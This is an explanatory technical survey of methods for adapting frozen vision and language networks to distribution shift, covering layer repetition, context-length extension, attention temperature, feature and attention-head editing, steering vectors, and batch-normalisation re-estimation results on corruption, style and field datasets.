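Circuit duplication sends the activations through a group of layers a second time. If a transformer has layers 0 to 11 and the group is layers 2 to 5, the network runs layers 0 to 5, then 2 to 5 again, and then 6 to 11. This adds no new weights but takes more computing time, because the network runs 16 layers instead of 12.

Repeating layers became known through language models. *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, by the blogger dnhkng, describes how repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B in 2024 put the model at the top of a public leaderboard. The blogger chose the layers by testing on hard mathematics questions and on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, repeated only attention layers and often found large gains from the first ones, so there is no general agreement on which part of a model to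 repeat.

*Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (Rost, 2026) applied the idea to AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs in 20 classes, such as octopus, turtle and coral. A frozen 12-layer DINOv3 model turned each photograph into features, and simple classifiers such as nearest neighbours used them to assign the class. Rost tried all 66 groups of two or more consecutive layers.

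Rost set aside 40% of the training images and used their labels to find the group of layers that gave the best results on them. It trained the classifiers on the rest and used the official test set only for the final score. One version used a single group for the whole dataset, and another chose a separate group for each class. The table gives macro-F1.

| Labelled images for the classifier | No repetition | One group for all classes | One group per class |
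|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per class | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| 20 per class | 0.804 | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| All that remained | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.875 |

A ConvNeXt network trained on the full training set scored 0.889. The gains in the last row are probably smaller than they look, because Rost chose the best classifier as well as the best group for each class. Rost reports elsewhere that the unchanged network scores 0.847 when it can also use the best classifier for each class. Compared with that score, the separate groups add 2.8 points instead of 4.3, and a single group adds less than one point.

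Even the row with five labelled images per class depends on many more labels, because choosing the layers used 40% of the training set. The experiment does not show whether those labels would have helped more as extra training data for the classifiers. Some classes are also very small. Octopus gained 2.4 points, but the test set contains only ten octopus images.

AQUA20 contains murky and discoloured photographs, but its training and test sets come from the same collection. Rost did not test whether layers chosen for one camera or stretch of water still help with another. The results therefore support repetition as a way to fit frozen features to a labelled task, but don't show whether it can correct a shift.

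Repeating layers can itself create a shift inside the network. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, ran groups of layers in the language model Gemma 2 2B three times, trying every start and end point. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, every version scored below the original model's 68.8%, some close to chance. The researchers think the later layers received activations unlike those in training.

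Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer an explanation and a remedy. A transformer layer adds an update to its input, so its output is x + F(x). Running it twice adds two full updates, while the next layers are trained to receive the result of one. Chen and colleagues instead take K smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F(xₖ)/K.

Suppose x is 8 and the update is always minus half the current value. One ordinary pass gives 8 − 4 = 4. A plain second pass gives 4 − 2 = 2. Two half-steps give 8 − 2 = 6 and then 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, which is close to the 4 that the later layers were trained to receive. The full method also blends the result with the output of one ordinary pass.

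Step size made a large difference. Six plain repetitions lowered one model's average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 points, while the version with small steps stayed stable up to 24 repetitions. The choice of layers also mattered. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four middle layers with small steps raised the score by 0.55 points, but repeating six lowered it by 0.82 and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

The method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, from 57.1% to 59.8%. Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by less than that, and six got worse. Some of these gains may come from choosing the settings on the same tests. In a cleaner trial, Chen and colleagues fixed the choice of layers before testing a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on all eight tests.

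Lys and colleagues found smaller effects when they averaged the repeated states with the original one. They chose the layers by labelled accuracy on WinoGrande and kept the same layers for the other tests. Gemma 2 2B improved from 68.8% to 69.5% on WinoGrande. Most gains were smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and Llama 3 8B got worse on some tests. Both groups used ordinary benchmarks, so it remains unknown whether the extra passes help or hurt accuracy on shifted inputs.

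### Inputs longer than those in training

A text longer than those a language model was trained on can be a distribution shift even if it contains only familiar words. Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate parts of each token's representation by an angle proportional to its position. This makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. A model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens has never processed a distance of 10,000, and its predictions often become unreliable at such distances.

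The simplest remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the positions into the old range. To extend the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, it divides every position by four, so position 10,000 becomes 2,500. Neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, a spacing that was also absent from training, so the method usually needs a short period of fine-tuning. A variant called NTK-aware scaling changes the slow rotations more than the fast ones, which encode the order of nearby tokens. It can work without fine-tuning for moderate extensions. YaRN, a later method, refines this approach and usually adds some fine-tuning.

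Self-Extend, introduced in 2024, needs no tuning. It keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and groups the positions of distant ones. If w is the size of the exact range and G the size of a group, a distance D greater than w becomes roughly

D/G + w − w/G.

With w = 1,024 and G = 4, a distance of 10,000 becomes 2,500 + 1,024 − 256 = 3,268, which is within the trained range. The longest usable input is (4,096 − 1,024) × 4 + 1,024 = 13,312 tokens, but the model loses the exact order of distant tokens within each group of four. That usually matters little for finding a fact many pages back, but could matter for copying a long number exactly. The method also requires choosing w and G.

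Evaluations of such methods often report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. It can barely change even when a model completely fails to use distant text. For example, suppose ten tokens in a 10,000-token document repeat a name that appears only at the beginning, and two models both have an average loss of 2 on the other 9,990 tokens. The first model can use the beginning and has a loss of 0.1 on each of the ten tokens, so its perplexity is 7.38. The second ignores everything except the most recent text and has a loss of 8 on each, so its perplexity is 7.43, only slightly higher, even though it gets the name wrong every time. A better test is to place a fact at different depths in a long text and ask the model for it.

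### Attention temperature

Long inputs also dilute attention. To set how much one token draws from each of the others, the network computes a score for each, divides the scores by a constant called the attention temperature, and converts them to weights with a softmax. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Unlike temperature scaling of a classifier's final scores, adjusting the attention temperature changes the computation inside the network.

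Suppose one relevant token has an attention score 8 points higher than each of the others. It receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 4,000) = 43% of the weight when there are 4,000 other tokens, but only 16% when there are 16,000. Lowering the temperature enough to multiply the score difference by 1.3 raises that 16% to 67%. YaRN makes an adjustment of about this size when extending the context of Llama models fourfold.

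Other shifts can call for a higher temperature. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) derives the best temperature for a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. Each example is a list of d numbers and a label, and the label is a weighted sum of the numbers plus noise. The weights stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts, so the model must infer them from the examples.

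In training, the inputs and the weights have a variance of 1, and the attention temperature is 1. In use, the inputs have variance a, the weights have variance b, and the noise has variance s². With l entries in the prompt, the best temperature is approximately

a + (s²/b + ad)/l.

For d = 50, l = 500 and almost no noise, the best temperature is 1 + 50/500 = 1.1 when nothing has shifted. If the variance of the inputs doubles, it becomes 2 + 100/500 = 2.2. Larger inputs produce larger attention scores, and the higher temperature compensates, much as re-estimation divides by a larger standard deviation. If only the noise variance rises, to 100, the best temperature is 1 + 150/500 = 1.3, because spreading the attention averages the noise over more examples. With 5,000 examples it falls to 1.03, since that many examples average out the noise anyway.

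In simulations, a change in the covariance of the inputs made the model less accurate than the best possible linear predictor, and the calculated temperature closed most of the gap. A change in the mean of the inputs did not reduce accuracy, because this form of attention subtracts the mean. The formula requires the new variances, which the owner of a deployed model rarely knows. For real language models, Demir and Doğan therefore suggest a temperature proportional to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean, which can be computed without labels.

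Demir and Doğan tested this on Llama 2 7B with science questions. Each prompt contained worked examples, some of which had relevant but wrong answers. Adjusting the temperature in all layers increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples, as the theory predicts. The distribution shift in this test is in the quality of the examples. They did not study inputs longer than those in training, so their formula cannot replace the adjustment that YaRN makes.

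## Editing the features a network relies on

Some networks fail on target data because they rely on a cue that no longer correlates with the label. Suppose a network tells waterbirds from landbirds by adding two features. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land. A positive total means "waterbird", so the network misclassifies a waterbird on land, which scores 1 − 2 = −1, and a landbird on water, which scores −1 + 2 = +1. In the source data, the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background, so the network is right 95% of the time. In the target data, half of each kind appear on each background, so accuracy falls to 50%.

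Re-estimating each feature's mean and variance cannot help, because they are the same in both datasets. The bird feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the background feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Only the correlation between the two features has changed, from 0.9 to 0. Reducing the weight of the background feature from 1 to 0.25 corrects every error, since the waterbird on land then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

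Such an edit works only if the network has also learned the right feature. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) cites evidence that networks misled by a cue have often learned the right feature but give it too little weight.

### Rewriting a rule in one layer

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, make a network respond to a new concept as it does to a familiar one. They adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. To teach a network that wooden wheels are wheels, it takes four steps:

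1. Take a photograph of a car, make a copy in which the wheels are wooden, and mark where the wheels are.
2. Choose a layer, and record the activations that enter it at the wooden wheels. These are the keys k*.
3. Run the original photograph through the network, and record what the layer produces at the ordinary wheels. These are the values v*.
4. Change the layer's weights W so that it turns k* into v*.

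The later layers then receive the activations of an ordinary wheel, whether the wooden wheel is on a car or a scooter. Many changes to W would achieve this for one photograph, so the method allows only changes of the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

Here d is the main direction of the keys, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k of other images. Gradient descent finds the vector Λ that brings the layer's output closest to v*. The added matrix has rank one, so it can only add multiples of Λ to the output. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the effect on inputs that are common in other images.

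For example, a layer with two inputs and one output has the weights (1, 0). A wooden wheel has the key (1, 1) and produces 1, but should produce 3. In other images the first input is usually larger, and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹d is then (1/9, 1), and Λ = 1.8 gives the new weights (1.2, 1.8). The wooden wheel now produces 3, and an ordinary input of (1, 0) produces 1.2 instead of 1. Without C⁻¹, the weights would be (2, 1), and the ordinary input would produce 2.

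Santurkar and colleagues tested the method on vehicles in snow. They pasted snow over the road in one photograph of a police van, then edited an ImageNet network to respond to the snow as it had to the road. Accuracy improved on real photographs of several other classes, such as school buses and fire engines, while fine-tuning on the same image did not help. The test used only about 20 photographs per class. The edit could also harm classes for which snow is a useful cue, such as skis, but the effect was slight. Of the 246 ImageNet test images containing snow, the network classified 227 correctly before the edit and 224 after.

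In another test, a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it made CLIP label household objects as iPods. An edit that mapped the word to blank paper, again from one example, corrected all the errors on six test photographs. Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones corrected most, but Santurkar and colleagues found that the network then labelled other images "teapot", the class of the training example, and recognised fewer real iPods.

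The researchers also compared editing with fine-tuning on a larger scale, using software to find concepts such as grass in standard photographs and restyle them, for example as snow. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the examples' own class, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. The edit uses no class labels, but the researchers used labelled, restyled images to choose the layer and other settings for both methods. They also left out cases where the concept defines the class, such as restyled dogs when the task is to name the breed.

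Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, argue that such edits are less reliable when the concept is new. If the concept's key points in a direction absent from the images used to compute C, the formula cannot protect the network's other responses. A single image may also represent a new domain poorly. Both problems shrink if the cue was already in the training data and the edit only has to reduce its influence. The snow test is closer to this case than it looks, because ImageNet already contains snow.

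Yang and colleagues also found that no single layer is always the best to edit. To choose one, they compare the network's predictions for an image that contains the cue and a cleaned copy, estimate how much editing each layer would reduce the difference, and edit the layer with the largest estimated reduction. One pair of images can be enough, but someone has to make the cleaned copy.

### Removing attention heads that carry the background

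Each attention layer of a transformer consists of several *heads*, which compute attention in parallel. The final features of CLIP's image encoder are a sum of contributions from its layers. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found that most of the direct effect comes from the heads in the last four attention layers. CLIP's image and text features share a space, so each head can be described in words. The paper's algorithm picks the sentence, out of 3,498, whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's descriptions all named places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", and another's were mostly about numbers of things.

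They applied this to Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. They read the descriptions, marked the heads whose descriptions were about location, and replaced each marked head's direct contribution with its average, so that it no longer varied between images. The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background, in percent.

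| CLIP network | Unchanged | Ten random heads replaced | Location heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-Large | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-Huge | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The random column gives the best of five attempts, so it overstates what an arbitrary choice would achieve. Overall accuracy also rose, by 7 to 11 points. But accuracy fell for some birds on their usual background, because the background had helped identify them. In ViT-Huge, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. That network's worst group may have gained little partly because the edit leaves in place any background information that reaches the output through later layers.

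*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) takes the idea further on the same dataset by separating heads that represent the species from heads that represent the background.

### Text pasted onto images

CLIP's tendency to be misled by written words is easier to isolate. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. To find the attention heads responsible, they added text to 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image fell on the text. They then switched heads off in order of this share, keeping a change only if it raised accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. This procedure switched off at most 10.1% of the heads.

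This search requires labelled images. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoid the need for labels by splitting each head's output into many features and collecting the images that activate each one. Images that activate a feature for cats resemble one another, while images that activate a feature for a written word may have only that word in common. Liu and colleagues switch off the heads whose image similarity is more than one standard deviation below the layer's average.

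The table shows their comparison in percentages averaged over five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix is an older method that uses labelled images to learn an addition to the class names. The last three columns show results on sets of images with misleading text.

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
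| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, only when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The version in the last row switches a head off only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. In the largest network, this reduced the loss on ordinary images from 2.9 points to 0.4. However, this version needs labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for "unusually large" using labelled images containing misleading text.

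Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to photographs of skin lesions, which lowered a CLIP-based melanoma detector's accuracy by up to 22 points. Switching off some attention heads recovered up to 19.3 points. This edit is unsuitable for tasks where text is useful, such as recognising a product by its label. It may also help less in systems such as LLaVA, which use CLIP's features for individual image patches, because those features can still carry information about the text.

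### Removing features from a text classifier

A single head or neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so switching it off can remove more than the misleading cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the activations x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is its strength for the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder misses. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any one input, which tends to make the directions easier to interpret than neurons.

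In their test, a classifier names a person's profession from a short biography. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most affect the classifier's predictions. It found 67, and the researchers inspected the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 features, many related to gender, to be irrelevant to profession and set all 55 to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses.

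| Classifier | All biographies | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original training set | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked better for the worst group than choosing them by gender labels. SHIFT does not require anyone to name the cue in advance, but the test was not blind because the researchers had built the misleading training set themselves. The language model was also very small, with 70 million parameters, and a larger one needs its own autoencoders, which take a lot of computing to train.

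### Adding a vector to a language model's activations

Engineers can also change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed *steering vector* to its activations. This resembles NEO's subtraction of the average features, but it happens inside the network, and the vector comes from examples of the desired behaviour rather than from target data.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as flattering the user. They ran the model on every question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that does not, and averaged the difference in activations at one layer to get the vector v. They then added λv at that layer, where λ sets the strength. To measure the effect, they subtracted the other answer's score from the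 desired answer's score and calculated the slope of this difference as λ increased. For example, if the difference rises from 1 to 4 as λ goes from −1.5 to 1.5, the slope is 1.

The effect varied widely between questions, which the average did not show. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The answer format was part of the cause, as some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" or "Yes", although the researchers had balanced the examples to prevent this.

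To test the vectors under shift, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly worked well with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to carry over less well when the new instructions changed how the model behaved without steering. This is inconvenient because people often want a vector for behaviour that the model does not normally show.

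*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a steering vector works better when the individual activation differences being averaged point in similar directions. If two differences are both (1, 0), their average has a cosine similarity of 1 with each. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the similarity is 0.71. Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters. An engineer can check both properties before using a vector, but should still test it with the prompts that the model will receive.

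### Finding the cue

The main objection to these edits is that the designer must already know what will change, or at least recognise the misleading cue. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this to the designer. The table compares what people had to supply for the classifier edits.

| Edit | What people supplied | Labels used to choose the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule editing | The concept and a pair of images | Correct classes, to choose the settings |
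| Location heads in CLIP | The cue and the role of each head | None |
| SHIFT | A judgement on each of 67 features | Only those of the misleading training set |
| Dyslexify | The cue | Correct classes, with and without added text |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | The cue | None |

Software can do some of the searching for cues. Santurkar and colleagues used their restyled images this way and found that one network's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25% when they changed the grass, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. This method finds only cues that the software can detect and restyle, and measuring the drop in accuracy requires labels. The drop also shows only that the network uses grass, not that grass will mislead it in future.

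For text classifiers, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge in SHIFT with a language model. It also found that a faster selection method with no judge was a good substitute for the original. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. Both make the search faster, but a judge that decides which features are irrelevant still needs a description of the task.

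When a cue and the label always occur together in the training data, no method can determine from that data alone whether the classifier should use the cue. If every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier of gender and a classifier of profession fit the labels equally well. Marks and colleagues point out that gender is the wrong signal because nobody intended the classifier to use it, and that intention is not in the data.

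A designer who suspects that a network relies on a misleading cue, such as the background, can collect a few labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, like tortoises in water and sea turtles on land. If the network does much worse on these than on ordinary examples, the suspicion is probably right. The designer can also use the same examples to check whether an edit helped. With enough of them, the designer could retrain only the last layer on balanced data instead of editing the network.

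## Results by kind of shift

Re-estimating a network's statistics and running Tent don't require anyone to identify a misleading cue first, so researchers have tried these methods on far more kinds of shift than they have any feature edit. Re-estimation has the longest record, with results ranging from a gain of 53 points on low-contrast images to a loss of 70 points under a strong label shift.

### One corruption at a time

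Guha Majumdar and Saha tested re-estimation, Tent and EATA in all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions at five severities). They used one pretrained network, a WideResNet-28-10, and gave each method a fresh copy for every condition. Each condition had 10,000 images, in batches of 200. The unchanged network averaged 73.5% accuracy. Re-estimation raised this by 12.2 points and Tent raised it by 13.3, but the gains depended heavily on the kind of corruption and its severity.

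| Conditions | Number | Gain from re-estimation | Gain from Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 20 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Digital effects | 20 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 20 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 30 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Severity 3 | 15 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Severity 4 or 5 | 30 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

Correction has less room to improve results on weather and digital effects because they do less damage. The hardest condition was the most severe impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The unchanged network scored 27.1% on it, compared with 63.7% after re-estimation and 67.0% with Tent.

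Re-estimation did worse than the unchanged network in seven conditions and Tent did worse in six, giving harm rates of 9.3% and 8.0%. These conditions were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unchanged network was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. At the lowest brightness severity, re-estimation lost 0.8 points and Tent lost 1.1.

The 95% confidence intervals for the two average gains overlap widely (9.4 to 15.1 points for re-estimation, 10.3 to 16.3 for Tent), so Guha Majumdar and Saha do not treat Tent's lead as established. But the intervals mainly reflect differences between conditions, which affect both methods alike, and Tent had the higher average at all five severities. A bigger limitation is that every condition uses the same network and the same 10,000 photographs, so the study provides far fewer than 75 independent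 tests.

EATA's accuracy differed from re-estimation's by an average of only 0.09 points, so its gradient steps had almost no effect, probably because of the settings. EATA skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, and the researchers set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.1/√0.1 = 0.32, so the filter would discard nearly every image. The result is therefore weak evidence about EATA with better settings.

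Re-estimation can also lower accuracy at the highest severity. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang et al.) gives results for each effect, averaged over three ResNet-18 networks. Re-estimation raised their average accuracy on the most severe CIFAR-10-C images from 57.5% to 78.0%. Among the four digital effects, accuracy rose by 53.0 points for low contrast and 33.4 for pixelation, but fell by 0.2 for elastic distortion and 1.7 for JPEG compression. It also fell by 0.6 for brightness. On CIFAR-100-C, the average rose from 33.0% to 53.3%, and accuracy did not fall for any effect.

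Networks trained on very large datasets are another exception. Nado and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of an EfficientNet whose training had included 300 million extra images, and the network did worse on ImageNet-C than with its stored statistics. They suggest that many of the extra images looked like the corrupted ones. This agrees with the earlier result for the networks trained on Instagram images.

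### Several corruptions in one batch

Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. ResNet-50's error was 61.1% with its stored statistics and 60.9% with new ones, an improvement of 0.2 points, compared with 11.5 points when the corruptions were kept separate. Two versions of the network without batch normalisation did better with no correction. The one with group normalisation had an error of 57.3%, and the one without normalisation layers, trained using a method called Fixup, had an error of 56.8%.

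Re-estimation helped in some other tests of mixed corruptions but not in all of them. In the tests of FIND, with batches of 64, re-estimation lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C but raised it on CIFAR-10-C. Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 corruptions in batches of 500 and found that re-estimation still improved calibration on both benchmarks, though by less than for separate corruptions. Larger batches give more precise statistics for the mixture, which may partly explain the difference. These results also use different measures, and calibration can improve when accuracy does not.

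Gradient-based methods can still improve accuracy a lot on mixed streams. Fan and colleagues repeated their tests with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses layer normalisation. On the 15 mixed corruptions, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 58.9% with Tent, 64.5% with EATA and 67.4% with MoETTA. BECoTTA, an earlier method that also uses experts, lowered accuracy to 50.2%. When the stream also included renditions, sketches and hard photographs, accuracy with BECoTTA fell to 28.3%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points over three runs.

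### Changes of style

On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, re-estimation lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. Schneider and colleagues also tested seven networks trained for robustness, and re-estimation lowered the error of all eight by between 1.8 and 5.3 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 improved only when re-estimation used more than 32 images. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation and no correction had an error of 61.2%, so on this dataset re-estimation worked better than changing the normalisation layer.

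Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D, which separates several styles, from the DomainNet pictures whose classes correspond to ImageNet's. They tested a ResNet-50 with statistics from batches of 128. They also tested their robust pseudo-labelling, which adjusts scales and offsets, over five passes through the target images. The figures are errors in percent.

| Pictures | Unchanged | Re-estimation | Robust pseudo-labelling |
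|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 76.0 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Sketches | 82.0 | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Paintings | 65.1 | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Infographics | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.1 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Real photographs | 40.1 | 41.1 | 37.3 |

Re-estimation helped most on clip art and sketches and made results worse on real photographs, as we would expect if it works by reversing changes in style. It also hurt all six robust versions of the network, which lost between 1.0 and 3.4 points on real photographs. Pseudo-labelling reduced the error even on these photographs, so adapting the weights could still help where re-estimating the statistics did not. Neither method made the network accurate on the quick drawings, which consist of a few pen strokes. The unchanged network misclassified almost all of them, so pseudo-labelling had few correct labels to learn from.

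*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that tests methods under the same conditions on many kinds of shift. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, re-estimation lowered the error from 39.5% to 27.6%. On OfficeHome, which also mixes art, clip art and photographs, the error went from 39.2% to 39.6%. Re-estimation therefore does not always help when the style changes. One possible reason is that PACS has seven classes and OfficeHome has 65. A batch of 64 images would contain about nine from each PACS class but only about one from each OfficeHome class, so the OfficeHome statistics would depend more on which classes happened to be present.

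NEO, which needs no batch normalisation, gained only one to two points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### New photographs of familiar classes

Two studies from 2020 seem to contradict each other on ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Schneider and colleagues found no change with large batches.

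Sampling noise probably explains the loss that Nado and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2. When Schneider and colleagues varied the batch size on ImageNet-V2 and on ordinary ImageNet test images, accuracy on both approached that of the unchanged network only as the batches grew. The stored statistics are already right for such images, so new ones can only add error. If each image supplies one independent value per channel, as in the simple model used earlier to choose N, the mean of 100 images is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the mean of 10,000 by a hundredth. Nado and colleagues used batches of 100 in their main ImageNet-C tests, and batches of that size could produce a loss like theirs on ImageNet-V2. The cropping effect that Burns and Steinhardt found may add to the loss.

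The less accurate network was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 6.5% instead of 8.5%. For ten networks with averaged predictions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.1% and calibration error rose from 2.0% to 2.6%.

TTAB includes a similar test on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs for CIFAR-10's classes. Re-estimation raised the error from 12.8% to 19.0%, so the drop in accuracy is not limited to ImageNet-V2.

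Re-estimation helped only slightly on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses. It lowered ResNet-50's error from 78.2% to 76.0%, and only with batches of more than about 64 to 128 images. Versions of the network with group normalisation and Fixup had errors of 70.8% and 71.5% without any correction. All three versions are about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the choice of normalisation made more difference on ObjectNet than re-estimation did. Schneider and colleagues point out that re-estimation helps only when many images share a shift, whereas ObjectNet's backgrounds and viewpoints differ from image to image.

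On ImageNet-A, Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50's error stayed above 99%. Nado and colleagues tested DenseNet-121, whose accuracy rose only from 1.80% to 1.87%. It still misclassified almost every photograph, but it was less confident, and its calibration error fell from 41% to 29%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A is the features the network learned to use, which new statistics cannot replace.

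### A changed class mix or a misleading cue

The largest loss in TTAB came from a strong label shift, where re-estimation raised the error from 7.8% to 77.8%. On Waterbirds, where the background stops predicting the bird, the error rose from 29.1% to 38.1%. If either kind of shift is suspected, it is therefore safer to compare the corrected network with the original on labelled examples before using it.

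### Data from the field

Results on data from laboratories, hospitals and satellites are more mixed than those on corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of ten tasks with shifts that occur in practice. In Camelyon17, the network has to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. In RxRx1, it has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The table gives accuracy in percent.

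| Images | Unchanged | Re-estimation | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, training hospitals | 81.4 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Camelyon17, validation hospital | 88.7 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| RxRx1, new experiments | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW, later years | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

The gain of 24.9 points at the test hospital is one of the largest on real data, but it may overstate how well re-estimation corrects a change of hospital. Re-estimation also gained 16.4 points on new images from the hospitals used in training, so the network's stored statistics seem to have been a poor fit even without a change of hospital. At the validation hospital, which was also new to the network, the gain was only 2.2 points. The starting accuracy also varies between training runs. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports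 70.8% for standard training on Camelyon17, and 82.0% when training included random colour changes that imitate differences in staining.

Rusak and colleagues think the other two datasets showed no gain because their test sets mix many experiments or world regions, with few images from each. Initial tests on two more WILDS datasets, PovertyMap and iWildCam, also showed no improvement.

A test with cell images is consistent with this explanation. *BatchBench* (2026) trains networks to identify which of 2,000 compounds cells were exposed to, then tests them on images from four laboratories that supplied no training data. Re-estimation used separate statistics for each test plate, the tray that holds the samples, so the images in each batch shared one plate's staining and lighting. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 17.5% to 24.4%. The comparison with RxRx1 is loose because the task and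 the network also differ.

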